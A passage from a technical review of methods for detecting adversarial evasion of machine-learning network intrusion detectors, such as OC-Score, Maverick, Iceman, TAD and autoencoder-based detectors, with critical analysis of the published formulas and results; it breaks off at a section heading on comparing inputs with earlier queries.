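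In *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, an earlier version of the work, Devos, Meert and Davis (2022) report an experiment that supports that assumption. They changed correctly classified test examples both deliberately, to flip the label, and at random, with the same largest change and the same number of altered features. The deliberate changes sent the examples to different leaves in far more trees. This is partly unavoidable, because a label cannot flip unless some leaves change, but it suggests that small random disturbances would raise the score much less than an attack. The difference was smaller on datasets with few features, where a random change is more likely to hit a feature that many trees use.

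### Detection on general datasets

For the 2023 paper, Devos and colleagues tested OC-Score on eight datasets, including forest cover, handwritten digits and web spam, but no network traffic. They trained XGBoost boosted trees, ordinary random forests, and GROOT forests, which are trained to resist small changes to the input. Each test set had 2,000 unmodified examples and 2,000 altered ones, 500 from each of four attacks. Two of the attacks search for the smallest change that flips the label, which tends to produce wrong predictions with low confidence. The other two produce wrong predictions with high confidence.

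The table gives the average AUC over the eight datasets. The uncertainty check uses only the model's probability $p$ and scores an input as $1-|2p-1|$, which is highest when $p$ is one half. The local outlier factor is a standard anomaly detector that flags inputs in sparse parts of feature space.

| Detector | Attack leaves the model | XGBoost | Random forest | GROOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC-Score | unsure | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
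| Uncertainty check | unsure | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Local outlier factor | unsure | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| OC-Score | confident | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Uncertainty check | confident | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Local outlier factor | confident | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

The uncertainty check did slightly better than OC-Score against attacks that stop just across the boundary, and it needs no stored data. An attacker who goes further past the boundary can make the model at least as confident about an altered input as about a clean one. The uncertainty check then fails, and OC-Score is the better choice. When Devos and colleagues averaged results over all four attacks, OC-Score equalled or beat every other method on every dataset, with an AUC between 0.85 and 1.00.

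With an AUC of 0.52 on XGBoost, the anomaly detector could hardly distinguish the least altered inputs from clean ones, because they remained in well-populated parts of feature space. OC-Score did distinguish them, by comparing their leaf lists. The anomaly detector had somewhat less trouble with GROOT forests, because an attacker has to make larger changes to fool them, and some of the altered inputs became outliers in feature space.

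OC-Score also did not need all of the training data, since its AUC declined only a little when Devos and colleagues kept a random tenth of the stored lists. They acknowledged in 2022 that choosing a threshold may be difficult in practice. The AUC does not reflect this difficulty because it averages over all thresholds.

### Maverick: an autoencoder in place of the search

OC-Score compares each new flow with every stored list for the predicted class, which takes too long for a car's internal network. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani first tried approximate nearest-neighbour search methods, but these raised too many false alarms. This is surprising because Devos and colleagues found that OC-Score suffered little from losing nine tenths of its stored lists. However, they used other data and measured the AUC, which can stay high while the false-positive rate at a particular threshold gets worse.

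Their solution, Maverick, replaces the search with an autoencoder. They train it to reconstruct the leaf lists of correctly classified training flows, and a list that it reconstructs badly is a sign of evasion. Maverick's autoencoder reconstructs a flow's route through the intrusion model, whereas the autoencoders described earlier reconstruct the flow's features to find attacks.

Ordinary reconstruction error would treat leaf 7 as further from leaf 1 than from leaf 6, although the numbers are only names. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani therefore clip each difference at 1:

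$$\text{CRMSE}(u,v) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(|u_i-v_i|,\,1)\right)^2}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are two leaf lists of length $n$. For whole numbers, each term is 0 if the leaves match and 1 if they differ, so the sum is the Hamming distance $h$ and the expression equals $h/\sqrt{n}$. The altered flood and benign flow A differ in three of five leaves, which gives $3/\sqrt{5} \approx 1.34$. Dividing by the constant $\sqrt{n}$ does not change which of two flows is further away.

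On this basis, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani describe Maverick as mathematically equivalent to OC-Score. Their proof covers the distance between a flow's leaf list and the nearest stored list, but Maverick measures the distance between the flow's list and the autoencoder's output. The proof does not show that this output equals the nearest stored list. An autoencoder may have learned enough about leaf lists in general to reproduce 1, 5, 2, 1, 3 perfectly, in which case the altered flood would score 0. It may also reconstruct a rare but clean list badly. Its output can also include fractions. If it returns 4.6 for a tree in which the flow reached leaf 5, that tree adds 0.4 to the sum of differences, although no leaf 4.6 exists.

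The proof also assumes that every clean flow is closer to the stored lists than every adversarial flow, whereas Devos and colleagues proved only a difference in averages. Maverick's stored lists come from both classes together. An altered attack keeps some of its original leaves, so pooling the classes can make it look less unusual. In the five-tree example, the nearest list would be that of malicious flow D, at a distance of 2. Experiments would therefore have to show how closely Maverick tracks OC-Score.

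The experiments used messages from two cars. The CIC-IoV-2024 dataset comes from a 2019 Ford and contains denial-of-service attacks and spoofing, in which an intruder sends false messages that appear to come from a genuine control unit. The HCRL-CAN-FD dataset comes from a 2021 Genesis G80 and contains flooding, random messages and attacks that cause malfunctions. The intrusion-detection model was a random forest on the first dataset and boosted trees on the second. Both models had 254 trees with a maximum depth of 10, and both classified the clean test data almost perfectly.

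In each of five rounds, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani trained the intrusion model on three fifths of the data and a substitute model on another fifth. They used the substitute to generate the altered messages and tested on the last fifth, with equal numbers of altered and unaltered messages. The table shows the average accuracy and the accuracy in the worst round.

| Dataset | OC-Score, average | OC-Score, lowest | Maverick, average | Maverick, lowest |
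|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IoV-2024 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| HCRL-CAN-FD | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani say the autoencoder had not finished learning in Maverick's worst round. They left the result unchanged to keep the rounds comparable. On these two datasets, the autoencoder was nearly as good as the exact search and fast enough to keep up with the messages.

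Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani altered only the data carried by each message and, for denial of service on the Ford, the message's identifier too. For car messages, these bits are themselves features, so an intruder could send the altered version directly, which is rarely true of flow statistics. The spoofed message must also still affect the car, which they did not test. They also do not report how many messages made to fool the substitute also fooled the real intrusion model.

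Maverick also tries to identify the type of attack behind an evasion. It trains a separate small autoencoder on each type and picks the type whose autoencoder best reconstructs the altered message. It identified the right type for 93.3% of the evasions on CIC-IoV-2024 and for all of them on HCRL-CAN-FD. Like MANDA, the method assumes that altered attacks keep recognisable features of their original type, and this assumption held in these tests.

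### Iceman: regions computed in advance

OC-Score and Maverick learn how the model behaves on clean traffic. A year before Maverick, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani (2024) introduced Iceman in *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*. Iceman instead works out, before deployment, where evasions could succeed.

This is feasible because a tree ensemble divides feature space into a finite number of boxes. Iceman builds on VoTE, a program by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani that can prove statements about tree ensembles. The designer chooses a budget, the most by which an attacker may change any feature. Around each training flow that the model classifies correctly, VoTE examines all the changes that the budget allows:

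1. It takes a box of possible changes and works out which labels the ensemble could give inside it.
2. If only the correct label is possible, the box is safe.
3. If only the wrong label is possible, every point in the box is an evasion, and Iceman records the box as a counterexample region.
4. If both labels are possible, VoTE splits the box and examines the parts.

VoTE normally stops at the first counterexample, because one is enough to show that the model is not robust. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani modified it to find every counterexample. The recorded boxes are exact and contain only inputs that the model misclassifies.

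Iceman loses that exactness when it stores the boxes, because it adds each box's limits to a separate collection of intervals for each feature, without recording which intervals belong together. Suppose one region covers flows that last 1 to 2 seconds and carry 100 to 200 bytes, and another covers flows that last 8 to 9 seconds and carry 900 to 1,000 bytes. Iceman stores two intervals for duration and two for bytes. A flow of 1.5 seconds and 950 bytes then falls inside a stored interval on both features, although it is in neither region. With five features, ten regions whose intervals do not overlap on any feature would give $10^5$ apparent regions, of which only ten are real. Storing intervals this way makes lookups very quick, but VoTE's guarantee no longer applies to them.

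At run time, Iceman gives each flow the score

$$\ell_{0,w}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \cdot \mathbf{1}(x_i \in r_i)$$

where $r_i$ is the collection of intervals for feature $i$. The weight $w_i$ is the feature's importance, measured by how much worse the model does when someone shuffles that feature's values.

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani call this score a distance and treat a flow as adversarial if its score is below a threshold. But the printed formula gives the highest score to a flow that is inside the intervals on every feature, so it would pass as clean. This contradicts their hypothesis that evasions lie in or near the counterexample regions.

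The choice of region may resolve the contradiction. Iceman separates the regions around known attacks, where small changes turn the label to benign, from the regions around benign flows, where small changes turn it to malicious. An attack that evades the model should end up in a region around known attacks, but the written procedure compares any flow labelled benign with the regions around benign flows. A clean benign flow shares many feature values with those regions and scores high, while a disguised attack shares fewer and scores low, so flagging low scores would work after all.

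If the program follows the paper exactly, Iceman checks, feature by feature, whether a flow resembles the surroundings of its predicted class, which is closer to estimating density than to searching for counterexamples. Otherwise, the paper misprints both the formula and the choice of region. The paper's results fit either reading, and only the program's code can show which is correct.

### Iceman, OC-Score and robust forests

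Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani compared Iceman with OC-Score and GROOT on two datasets of network traffic, including one from internet-connected devices (CIC-IoT-2023), and two of car messages. They generated between 2,000 and 23,000 altered samples per dataset and added an equal number of unaltered ones. The budgets were small, between 0.01% and 0.5% of each feature's range. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

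| Dataset | Protected model | GROOT | OC-Score | Iceman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APA-DDoS | 50 boosted trees, depth 5 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| CIC-IoT-2023 | 25 boosted trees, depth 5 | 85 | 97 | 98 |
| HCRL-Survival-Analysis | random forest, 50 trees, depth 10 | 88 | 98 | 99 |
| CIC-IoV-2024 | random forest, 25 trees, depth 10 | 74 | 56 | 100 |

Accuracy here means the share of samples that end up with the correct label, benign or malicious. GROOT is a more robust intrusion model with no separate detector, so it can be scored only on that label. With OC-Score or Iceman, a flag reverses the intrusion model's verdict. The paper's other figures follow the same convention, so its "true-positive rate" is the share of attacks, altered or not, that end up labelled as attacks. OC-Score's results on CIC-IoV-2024 confirm this. Its true-positive rate was 50% and its true-negative rate was 74%. If "positive"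 meant "altered", its accuracy would be 62%, not 56%, because the test set had equal numbers of altered and unaltered samples.

The accuracy can still measure evasion detection. The intrusion model made almost no errors on clean CIC-IoV-2024 data, so if every altered message fooled it, a final label is wrong only when the detector misses an altered message or flags a clean one. OC-Score therefore classified about 56% of the messages correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

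GROOT matched Iceman on APA-DDoS and did worse on the other datasets. On CIC-IoV-2024 it labelled 89% of the benign samples as attacks, which would make it unusable for an operator. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani found that, in that dataset, more attacks than benign samples lay near the decision boundary, and they believe GROOT expanded the region it treats as malicious until it included most benign traffic. The comparison favours GROOT in one way, because the altered samples were optimised against the unprotected models, not the GROOT forests.

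Iceman had advantages too. Its designers used VoTE both to build the regions and, along with a similar program, to generate the attacks. They also searched extensively for the best thresholds for both Iceman and OC-Score, but did not state which data they used. The near-perfect results show that Iceman can detect small changes of the kind it was built for. An attack that exceeds the budget would fall outside the boxes that VoTE examined, and the experiments do not cover that case.

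### Why OC-Score had 56% accuracy in one paper and 100% in the other

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani wrote both papers, and both test OC-Score on CIC-IoV-2024 with a random forest of depth 10. The earlier paper reports 56% for OC-Score. The later one, on Maverick, reports 100% and does not mention the earlier result or Iceman. The two set-ups differ in several ways.

| | Iceman paper | Maverick paper |
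|---|---|---|
| Trees in the forest | 25 | 254 |
| Model attacked directly | the protected forest | a substitute |
| Permitted changes | up to 0.5% of a feature's range | message data; also the identifier for denial of service |
| OC-Score threshold | 10 | not stated |
| Evaluation | one split of the data | five rounds |

The number of trees is the most obvious candidate. With 25 trees, OC-Score can take only 26 values. Suppose clean messages differ from their nearest stored list in 10% of the trees on average, and altered ones in 25%. In the 25-tree forest, that is an average of 2.5 and 6.25 differing leaves, close enough for chance variation to mix the two groups. In the large forest, the averages are about 25 and 64, so the groups overlap much less. The actual gain is smaller, because trees in the same forest resemble one another and often change leaves together.

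OC-Score can still work on a small ensemble. It reached 97% on CIC-IoT-2023 with 25 boosted trees but only 50% on APA-DDoS with 50 deeper ones, so the data or the attack must also matter.

The attacks may have left weaker traces in the Iceman experiments than in the Maverick ones. An attacker who works directly on the protected forest can stop as soon as its vote changes, when the message has changed only a few of the leaves it reaches. Changes that fool a substitute do not line up with the protected forest's thresholds, so they may send a message through more unusual leaves. The Iceman experiments also limited changes to 0.5%, which allows a byte of message data to move by only one step if it runs from 0 to 255. The Maverick paper states no comparable limit, and larger changes would make altered messages easier to detect.

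A poor threshold is a less likely explanation. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani tuned it, and their best value, 10 of 25 leaves, was very high, which suggests that many clean messages also reached unfamiliar combinations. They report an AUC of 0.38 for OC-Score on this dataset. If that figure refers to altered and unaltered messages, then OC-Score tended to rank clean messages as more suspicious, and no threshold could have corrected that.

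Neither paper varies one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so the cause is still unknown. An experiment that attacked forests of 25, 50, 100 and 254 trees in the same way would narrow it down. Until then, an operator with a small ensemble cannot assume that the 100% applies. The same caution applies to Maverick, which uses the same leaf lists and has been tested only on ensembles of 254 trees.

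## Detecting evasion of neural networks

A neural network has no leaf lists, but it does compute intermediate values on the way to a label, and an evasion can leave traces in them. Each hidden layer multiplies the values it receives by learned weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$:

$$h_k = \sigma(W_k h_{k-1} + b_k), \qquad h_0 = x$$

The numbers in $h_k$ are the layer's activations. A network can label two flows "benign" even when their activations are very different, much as a forest can give two flows the same label even when they reach different leaves.

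### A second classifier on the activations

The most direct approach is to record the network's activations for clean and adversarial flows and train a second classifier to tell them apart. *Defending network intrusion detection systems against adversarial evasion attacks* (Pawlicki, Choras and Kozik, 2020) applies this approach to an intrusion model for CICIDS2017. The intrusion model stays unchanged, and it already computes the activations when it classifies a flow. However, the second classifier needs adversarial flows to train on, and it can only use information that the intrusion model's layers have kept.

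That second limitation can be serious, as Debicha found while developing TAD (*Protecting network intrusion detection systems from evasion attacks*, 2023). Debicha built an intrusion model with three hidden layers of 256 neurons and attached an evasion detector to each layer. Each detector started with the intrusion model's layers up to that point and added one or two new ones. Debicha compared three ways of handling the layers taken from the intrusion model, using FGSM attacks on the NSL-KDD dataset. The ranges cover four detector sizes.

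| Borrowed layers | Detector's score | Intrusion model's F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Kept frozen | 83.6–86.1% | unchanged |
| Shared and retrained | 96.1–96.9% | fell by 0.6–4.8% |
| Copied, with the copy retrained | 96.8–97.3% | unchanged |

The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number. Debicha calls the detector's score a detection rate, but it behaves like accuracy. A detector that flags almost nothing scores 50%, because half of each test set is clean and half is adversarial.

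The frozen version, a classifier on hidden activations, scored more than ten percentage points lower than the copied version. Layers trained to separate benign from malicious traffic may discard details that would reveal an alteration. This seems more likely than Debicha's explanation, that retraining helps because detecting intrusions and detecting evasions are similar tasks. If they were that similar, the frozen layers should have worked nearly as well. TAD therefore retrains copies of the layers, which takes more computation but leaves the intrusion model untouched.

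### Checking whether the layers agree

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, present a detector that needs no adversarial examples. They train small networks on unaltered images to work backwards from the last hidden layer $h_L$ and reconstruct the earlier ones. If $R_k$ is the network that reconstructs layer $k$, its error on input $x$ is

$$e_k(x) = \|h_k(x) - R_k(h_L(x))\|^2$$

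On unaltered images the errors are of similar size in every layer. An attack often makes one or two of them much larger. The detector's first score measures this unevenness and multiplies it by the logarithm of the average error:

$$\text{RT}(x) = \left(\log K - H(p)\right)\,\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k e_k(x)\right)$$

$K$ is the number of reconstructed layers, and $p$ turns the errors into shares that add up to 1, giving the largest errors disproportionately large shares. $H(p)$ is the entropy of those shares, which reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when the shares are equal. With four errors of 1, the first factor is 0, so the score is 0. With errors of 1, 1, 1 and 6, the first factor is about 1.27 and the second about 0.81, for a score of 1.03. Four errors of 6 would also score 0, so an attack that disturbed every layer equally would escape this test however large the disturbance.

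The output layer has no later layer from which to reconstruct it, so Yun and colleagues use a different score for it. They apply a few learned transformations to the image and compare the change in the network's output with the change in its hidden layers. A large change in the output for a small change in the hidden layers suggests that the input is close to the decision boundary. MANDA's boundary test is similar but uses random noise instead of learned transformations. Yun and colleagues combine the two scores by ranking each against the scores of unaltered images and flagging an input if either is extreme.

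They tested the underlying assumption on 12 combinations of image dataset and network. For each layer, they measured how much a change to the input grew as it passed through, and used harmless changes such as cropping, flipping and random noise to set a normal range. At least one layer exceeded that range for 87.5% of attacked images and 3.6% of harmlessly changed ones. The combined detector had an AUC of at least 0.96 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. On the larger ImageNet collection, its AUC ranged from 0.91 against Carlini-Wagner to nearly 1.00 against PGD.

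These results may not hold for network traffic, partly because an intrusion model may have too few layers for the method to work. Yun and colleagues used networks with many layers, but the model that Wang and colleagues attacked had a single hidden layer, so there would be no earlier layer to reconstruct. Debicha's three layers would give only two reconstruction errors, which are too few for "a few large shifts among many" to mean much.

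The fitting examples would also have to include unaltered attacks. Yun and colleagues call their unaltered images "benign", but in security the word means harmless, and an operator who read it that way and fitted the detector only to harmless traffic might get an alarm for every ordinary port scan. Even with attacks included, a new type of attack could produce unfamiliar activations without any attempt at evasion.

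For this method to work on traffic, harmless variation would have to disturb the neural network's layers less than an attack does. Flow records have no equivalent of cropping or flipping, so the harmless variation to test is congestion, lost packets and software updates, which can shift several features at once. Applying the learned transformations to a flow, unlike an image, could also produce an impossible input, such as one with a fractional protocol flag or a duration that contradicts the packet gaps. The neural network's response to such inputs may be a poor guide to its response to real ones.

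Finally, the threshold is reliable only if future clean inputs resemble those used to set it. When Yun and colleagues severely changed the image distribution, the detector flagged too many clean images until they recalibrated it on the new distribution. Drift in network traffic would also require recalibration, using fresh traffic that the operator knows to be clean.

### Where an autoencoder's error falls

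If the intrusion model is an autoencoder, an evasion detector can examine the reconstruction error that the model already computes. *Kitsune* (2018) describes an influential model of this type, which learns as traffic arrives and can run on one core of a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Kitsune performed nearly as well as methods that process a whole dataset at once, and sometimes better.

Kitsune divides the work among several small autoencoders. It groups correlated features into clusters and gives each cluster to its own autoencoder, which returns the root-mean-square error between its $n$ inputs and their reconstructions:

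$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2}$$

A final autoencoder is trained to reconstruct these errors, and its reconstruction error is the anomaly score. Kitsune can therefore learn which clusters usually have high errors in ordinary traffic. A moderate error in a cluster where errors are usually low may raise the score more than a larger error in a cluster where they are usually high.

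Bunzel and Siwakoti use the location of the error to find evasions. Their intrusion model receives windows of 235 packets, with one row per packet and one column per bit. The first 32 of the 235 columns hold the time since the previous packet, and the others hold addresses, ports and packet length. The attack they study alters only the timing columns, so their Residual Localisation Detector (RLD) measures what share of the total error falls there:

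$$S = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{32} e_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{235} e_j}$$

Here $e_j$ is the absolute error in column $j$, summed over all packets in the window. If the error were spread evenly over the columns, $S$ would be $32/235 \approx 0.136$. RLD flags a window when $S$ reaches 0.160.

The data came from real household devices, including cameras, televisions and speakers. Windows from the cameras had an average score of about 0.037 when clean and about 0.32 when altered. The gap was much narrower for ARP spoofing, in which an intruder impersonates another device on the local network, with averages of 0.12 for clean windows and 0.19 for altered ones.

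Over all traces, RLD flagged 2 of 39,058 clean windows and missed 111 of 39,058 adversarial ones, a true-positive rate of 99.7%. But in two traces from a Lenovo smart bulb, it caught only 28% of the altered port-scan windows and 24% of the altered service-detection windows. (Service detection is a search for the programs that run on a device.)

Pooling hides this failure because the bulb contributed so few windows. RLD missed 72% of the adversarial windows in one trace and 76% in the other. Since it missed only 111 windows in total, these two traces together held at most $111/0.72 \approx 154$ adversarial windows, or 0.4% of the total. RLD could have missed all of them and still reached a pooled rate of 99.6%. Weighting each trace equally would have revealed the problem. For example, if there were 20 traces and RLD were perfect on the other 18, the average would be 92.6%. Bunzel and Siwakoti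 suggest that the detector performs poorly when the autoencoder reconstructs altered traffic much as it does benign traffic.

It is also unclear what kind of traffic RLD was tested on when it raised the two false alarms. Bunzel and Siwakoti's true-negative rate is meant to cover benign windows, but they give "clean" scores for ARP spoofing, and there are as many clean windows as altered ones. This suggests that the clean set contains the same attacks before alteration. If it contains little else, the result is almost no evidence of how often RLD would flag harmless traffic.

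### Altered windows that no network could carry

RLD's adversarial windows existed only in computer memory. Every timing bit in a real packet is 0 or 1. The attack adds or subtracts 0.5 and clips the result to the range 0 to 1, so each bit it changes becomes exactly 0.5 under the encoding Bunzel and Siwakoti describe. A check for values other than 0 and 1 should have caught all the altered windows, including those from the bulb, with no false alarms. RLD's 99.7% is therefore weak evidence that timing errors would reveal an attack in real packets.

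It is also uncertain whether these windows evaded the intrusion model. Evasion requires a lower total error, but RLD's scores suggest a higher one. If the camera averages describe the same windows before and after the attack, and the error outside the timing columns stayed constant, the rise in $S$ from 0.037 to 0.32 means the total error grew by about 42%. However, the error outside the timing columns may have fallen, because the altered timing may have improved the reconstruction of the other columns. The paper's attack formula also increases the error, but it may have the wrong sign, since the paper defines its anomaly score as the negative of the error. Bunzel and Siwakoti do not report the share of altered windows that the intrusion model accepted as benign, which would settle the question.

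Their other detector, Feature-Space Perturbation Consistency (FPC), works on packets that someone could actually send. It is a separate small autoencoder that receives only the timing bits, $235 \times 32 = 7{,}520$ values per window. Bunzel and Siwakoti trained it on the timing bits of clean windows. It flags a window if the reconstruction error exceeds the 99th percentile of clean errors. FPC flagged 1,323 of 1,342 adversarial windows (98.6%) and one of 1,342 clean windows.

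For this test, they saved the altered traffic as a capture file and read it back, which, as described earlier, largely undid the evasion. Most of FPC's adversarial windows were therefore failed evasions that the intrusion model could probably have caught on its own. If FPC ran after the intrusion model and checked only traffic labelled benign, many of these windows would never reach FPC.

The 98.6% therefore measures how often FPC flags timing that has been through the attack software and the conversion back to packets. Such timing could look unusual for at least three reasons: some of the alteration remains, the conversion rounds and reorders timestamps, or the attack itself sends packets at unusual intervals, as a port scan does compared with a camera. Running unaltered attacks through the same conversion would help separate these causes. If FPC flagged those too, it would be responding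 to the conversion or the attack, not to evasion.

A more useful figure would be FPC's true-positive rate on converted windows that the intrusion model still labels benign. RLD's test used windows that could not exist as packets, and FPC's used packets that mostly no longer evaded the intrusion model, so the experiments don't show how either detector handles a successful evasion in real traffic. Both detectors also have to wait for 235 packets. Bunzel and Siwakoti assumed an attacker unaware of the detectors, and they acknowledge that someone who altered other fields and left the timing alone might escape both.

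### When several models share a weakness

A detector that examines one group of features can miss changes to other features, so an operator might combine several detectors. The gain depends on whether they fail on different flows.

Debicha first tested this with ordinary intrusion detection models, training a neural network on half of the NSL-KDD training data and five other models on the other half: a decision tree, a random forest and three models that separate classes with a mathematical boundary. Debicha then altered test records to fool the neural network and passed them to the other five. All five lost accuracy, though the decision tree and random forest lost the least. A majority vote among the five also lost accuracy, because voting corrects mistakes that models make separately, and the same altered records fooled several models at once.

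Debicha then applied Detect & Reject, which trains each model to recognise "adversarial" as a third class beside "normal" and "abnormal" and rejects any record that receives this label. Khettaf and Bouzar-Benlabiod's second stage and Alatawi's group of models, described earlier, use the same idea. All five of Debicha's models became more robust, the tree and the forest most of all. Debicha trained them on PGD and tested them on PGD and FGSM, which both push features in the direction of the gradient, so the test does not show how well the third class would work against a very different attack.

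### Three ways to combine verdicts

TAD keeps the detectors separate from the intrusion model and combines their verdicts. The simplest rule is a majority vote, which ignores how sure each detector is. Bayesian fusion takes confidence into account. Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, write it as

$$P_a = \frac{\sum_i w_i P_{ai}}{\sum_i w_i P_{ai} + \sum_i w_i P_{ci}}$$

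where $P_{ai}$ and $P_{ci}$ are detector $i$'s probabilities that the flow is adversarial or clean, and $w_i$ is the weight given to that detector.

Suppose an attacker has changed only the timing of a flow. A timing detector gives a probability of 0.9 that the flow is adversarial, a packet-size detector gives 0.4, and a port detector gives 0.3. Their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The numerator is

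$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.63$$

The corresponding sum for "clean" is 0.37, so $P_a = 0.63$ and the system flags the flow. A majority vote would have passed it, because two of the three detectors give "clean" the higher probability. Despite its name, the rule is a weighted average whenever each detector's two probabilities add up to 1. TAD weights the detectors equally, which gives 0.53 in this example.

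The Dempster-Shafer rule multiplies the detectors' degrees of belief and rescales the result, which gives 0.72 here without weights. It also lets a detector assign some belief to "either", so a lack of evidence need not count toward "clean".

### TAD in series and in parallel

Debicha tested two arrangements of TAD on NSL-KDD and CICIDS2017. Besides FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, Debicha used DeepFool, which also looks for a small change that moves a record across the decision boundary. The attacks changed feature vectors by at most 10% and left features such as the protocol unchanged. Debicha counted every altered record as adversarial, whether or not it fooled the intrusion model.

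In the serial arrangement, the detectors sit on successive layers of a single network, as in the test of borrowed layers above. They gave almost the same scores, and combining them raised the best average from 69.99% to at most 70.71% on NSL-KDD and from 76.28% to at most 78.30% on CICIDS2017. Each later detector started from the same input as the one before, and most of them apparently made the same mistakes.

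The parallel arrangement uses Kitsune's division of features into clusters, but Debicha replaced the autoencoders with neural networks trained on labelled traffic. Each cluster has its own evasion detector, which makes nine detectors for NSL-KDD and five for CICIDS2017. Many detectors scored 50% against a given attack, probably because the attack hardly changed their features, while others scored close to 100%. The table gives scores in per cent, averaged over all combinations of training and test attack.

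| Dataset | Best single detector | Majority vote | Bayesian average | Dempster-Shafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 73.71 | 65.14 | 80.56 | 81.85 |
| CICIDS2017 | 86.96 | 80.07 | 86.41 | 88.67 |

The majority vote did worse than the best single detector on both datasets because the detectors that received unaltered features outvoted those that received altered ones. Dempster-Shafer improved on the best detector by eight percentage points on NSL-KDD but by less than two on CICIDS2017, where the simple average did slightly worse than the best detector. However, the operator would not know in advance which detector would be best, and the best one could change with the attack.

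The averages conceal large differences between attacks. This table shows the Dempster-Shafer scores on CICIDS2017, in per cent.

| Attack used for training | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100.00 | 99.99 | 51.11 | 69.37 |
| PGD | 99.96 | 100.00 | 51.29 | 70.05 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.35 | 95.89 | 96.41 | 89.08 |
| DeepFool | 99.79 | 99.49 | 75.43 | 97.97 |
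| All four | 99.87 | 99.84 | 88.38 | 91.69 |

These scores can be higher than the corresponding true-positive rates. Each test set combines the same clean records with altered copies of them, so the score is the average of the true-positive rate and the share of clean records left unflagged. After training on FGSM, TAD scored 100.00% on the FGSM test, so it flagged practically no clean records. Its 51.11% against Carlini-Wagner therefore corresponds to a true-positive rate of only about 2%. When trained on all four attacks, TAD had a false-positive rate of at most 0.26%, so its score of 88.38% means it detected about 77% of the Carlini-Wagner records.

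On CICIDS2017, training TAD on Carlini-Wagner, the hardest attack to detect, also prepared it well for the other attacks. This did not hold on NSL-KDD, where TAD trained on Carlini-Wagner scored 93.12% against the same attack but only 61.36% against FGSM and 54.28% against PGD. A defender who cannot list the likely attacks therefore has no guarantee that training on one of them will cover the rest.

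### Thirteen detectors with one feature each

In March 2026, Debicha and colleagues divided features as finely as possible, protecting intrusion models for internet-connected devices with thirteen detectors that each examine a single feature. The detectors' combined output determines which traffic reaches the intrusion model. The attacker altered flows using a substitute model, without access to the real one. The protected models were a nearest-neighbour classifier and three models built from decision trees, so the results concern the method of combining detectors more than neural networks.

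The table shows the intrusion models' average detection rate in per cent, over four types of substitute.

| Intrusion model | No evasion detector | Bayesian fusion | Dempster-Shafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 49 | 68 | 68 |
| Random forest | 53 | 67 | 70 |
| Decision tree | 52 | 60 | 63 |
| XGBoost | 64 | 70 | 74 |

Debicha and colleagues say the improvement is often more than 20%. Some pairings of intrusion model and substitute gained more than 20 percentage points, but none of the averages did. The results are also much weaker than TAD's best, even though the detectors were trained on the same method of alteration they faced in the test. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because TAD's scores include clean records, while these rates measure the intrusion model's performance on adversarial traffic.

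The design probably limits what the filter can detect. A detector that receives only a flow's duration cannot detect when the duration contradicts the packet rate. The attacker cannot change five of the thirteen features, including the protocol and the number of packets sent back. The adversarial flows all started as attacks, so detectors on these five features can learn to tell attacks from benign traffic, but not altered attacks from unaltered ones.

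Debicha and colleagues base each detector's weight only on its true-positive rate, so a detector that flagged every flow would receive the highest weight. They state that the filter preserves performance on clean traffic, but their reported defence results include no false-positive rate to support this.

In one pairing, adding the filter with Bayesian fusion lowered the decision tree's detection rate from 50% to 39% on flows altered with a random forest as the substitute. Dempster-Shafer fusion raised it to 56%. The rate may cover only the flows that pass through the filter, because the filter could not lower it if the flows it stopped counted as detected. Suppose the tree catches 50 of 100 adversarial flows, and the filter removes 18 of those 50. The tree then catches 32 of the remaining 82, or 39%, although the system still stops 50. On this reading, the filter did not change the total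 in this pairing because it stopped only flows that the tree would have caught anyway. This is a guess, as Debicha and colleagues do not explain the drop.

They also compared the thirteen detectors with a single classifier trained to recognise adversarial flows. The combined detectors were clearly better only when they protected the decision tree, and most detection rates were below 80% with either defence.

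## Detecting the probing that precedes an evasion

An evasion detector that examines one flow at a time ignores earlier traffic from the same source. That traffic can be useful because an attacker who cannot compute the intrusion model's gradient may have to find an evasion by trial and error. Each attempt is a query, an input sent to learn how the model responds.

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras tested five black-box attacks from image research against neural networks that separate benign from malicious traffic. The average number of queries per successful evasion ranged from 357 to 94,905.

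An attacker's probing queries resemble one another for two reasons, according to Chen, Carlini and Wagner's *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). The attack moves in small steps, so each attempt is close to the one before. If the model returns only a label, the attack must also try many points around its current position to estimate where the decision boundary is.

A test that examines each flow separately can miss this pattern, because most of the queries are not successful evasions and any one of them could be an ordinary variant of a known attack. *AdvQDet* (2024), which concerns image classifiers, notes that most detection methods were developed for white-box attacks and cannot detect such intermediate queries. MANDA's boundary test might flag some of these queries, because many lie near the decision boundary, but it would not link them.

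### Comparing each input with earlier ones

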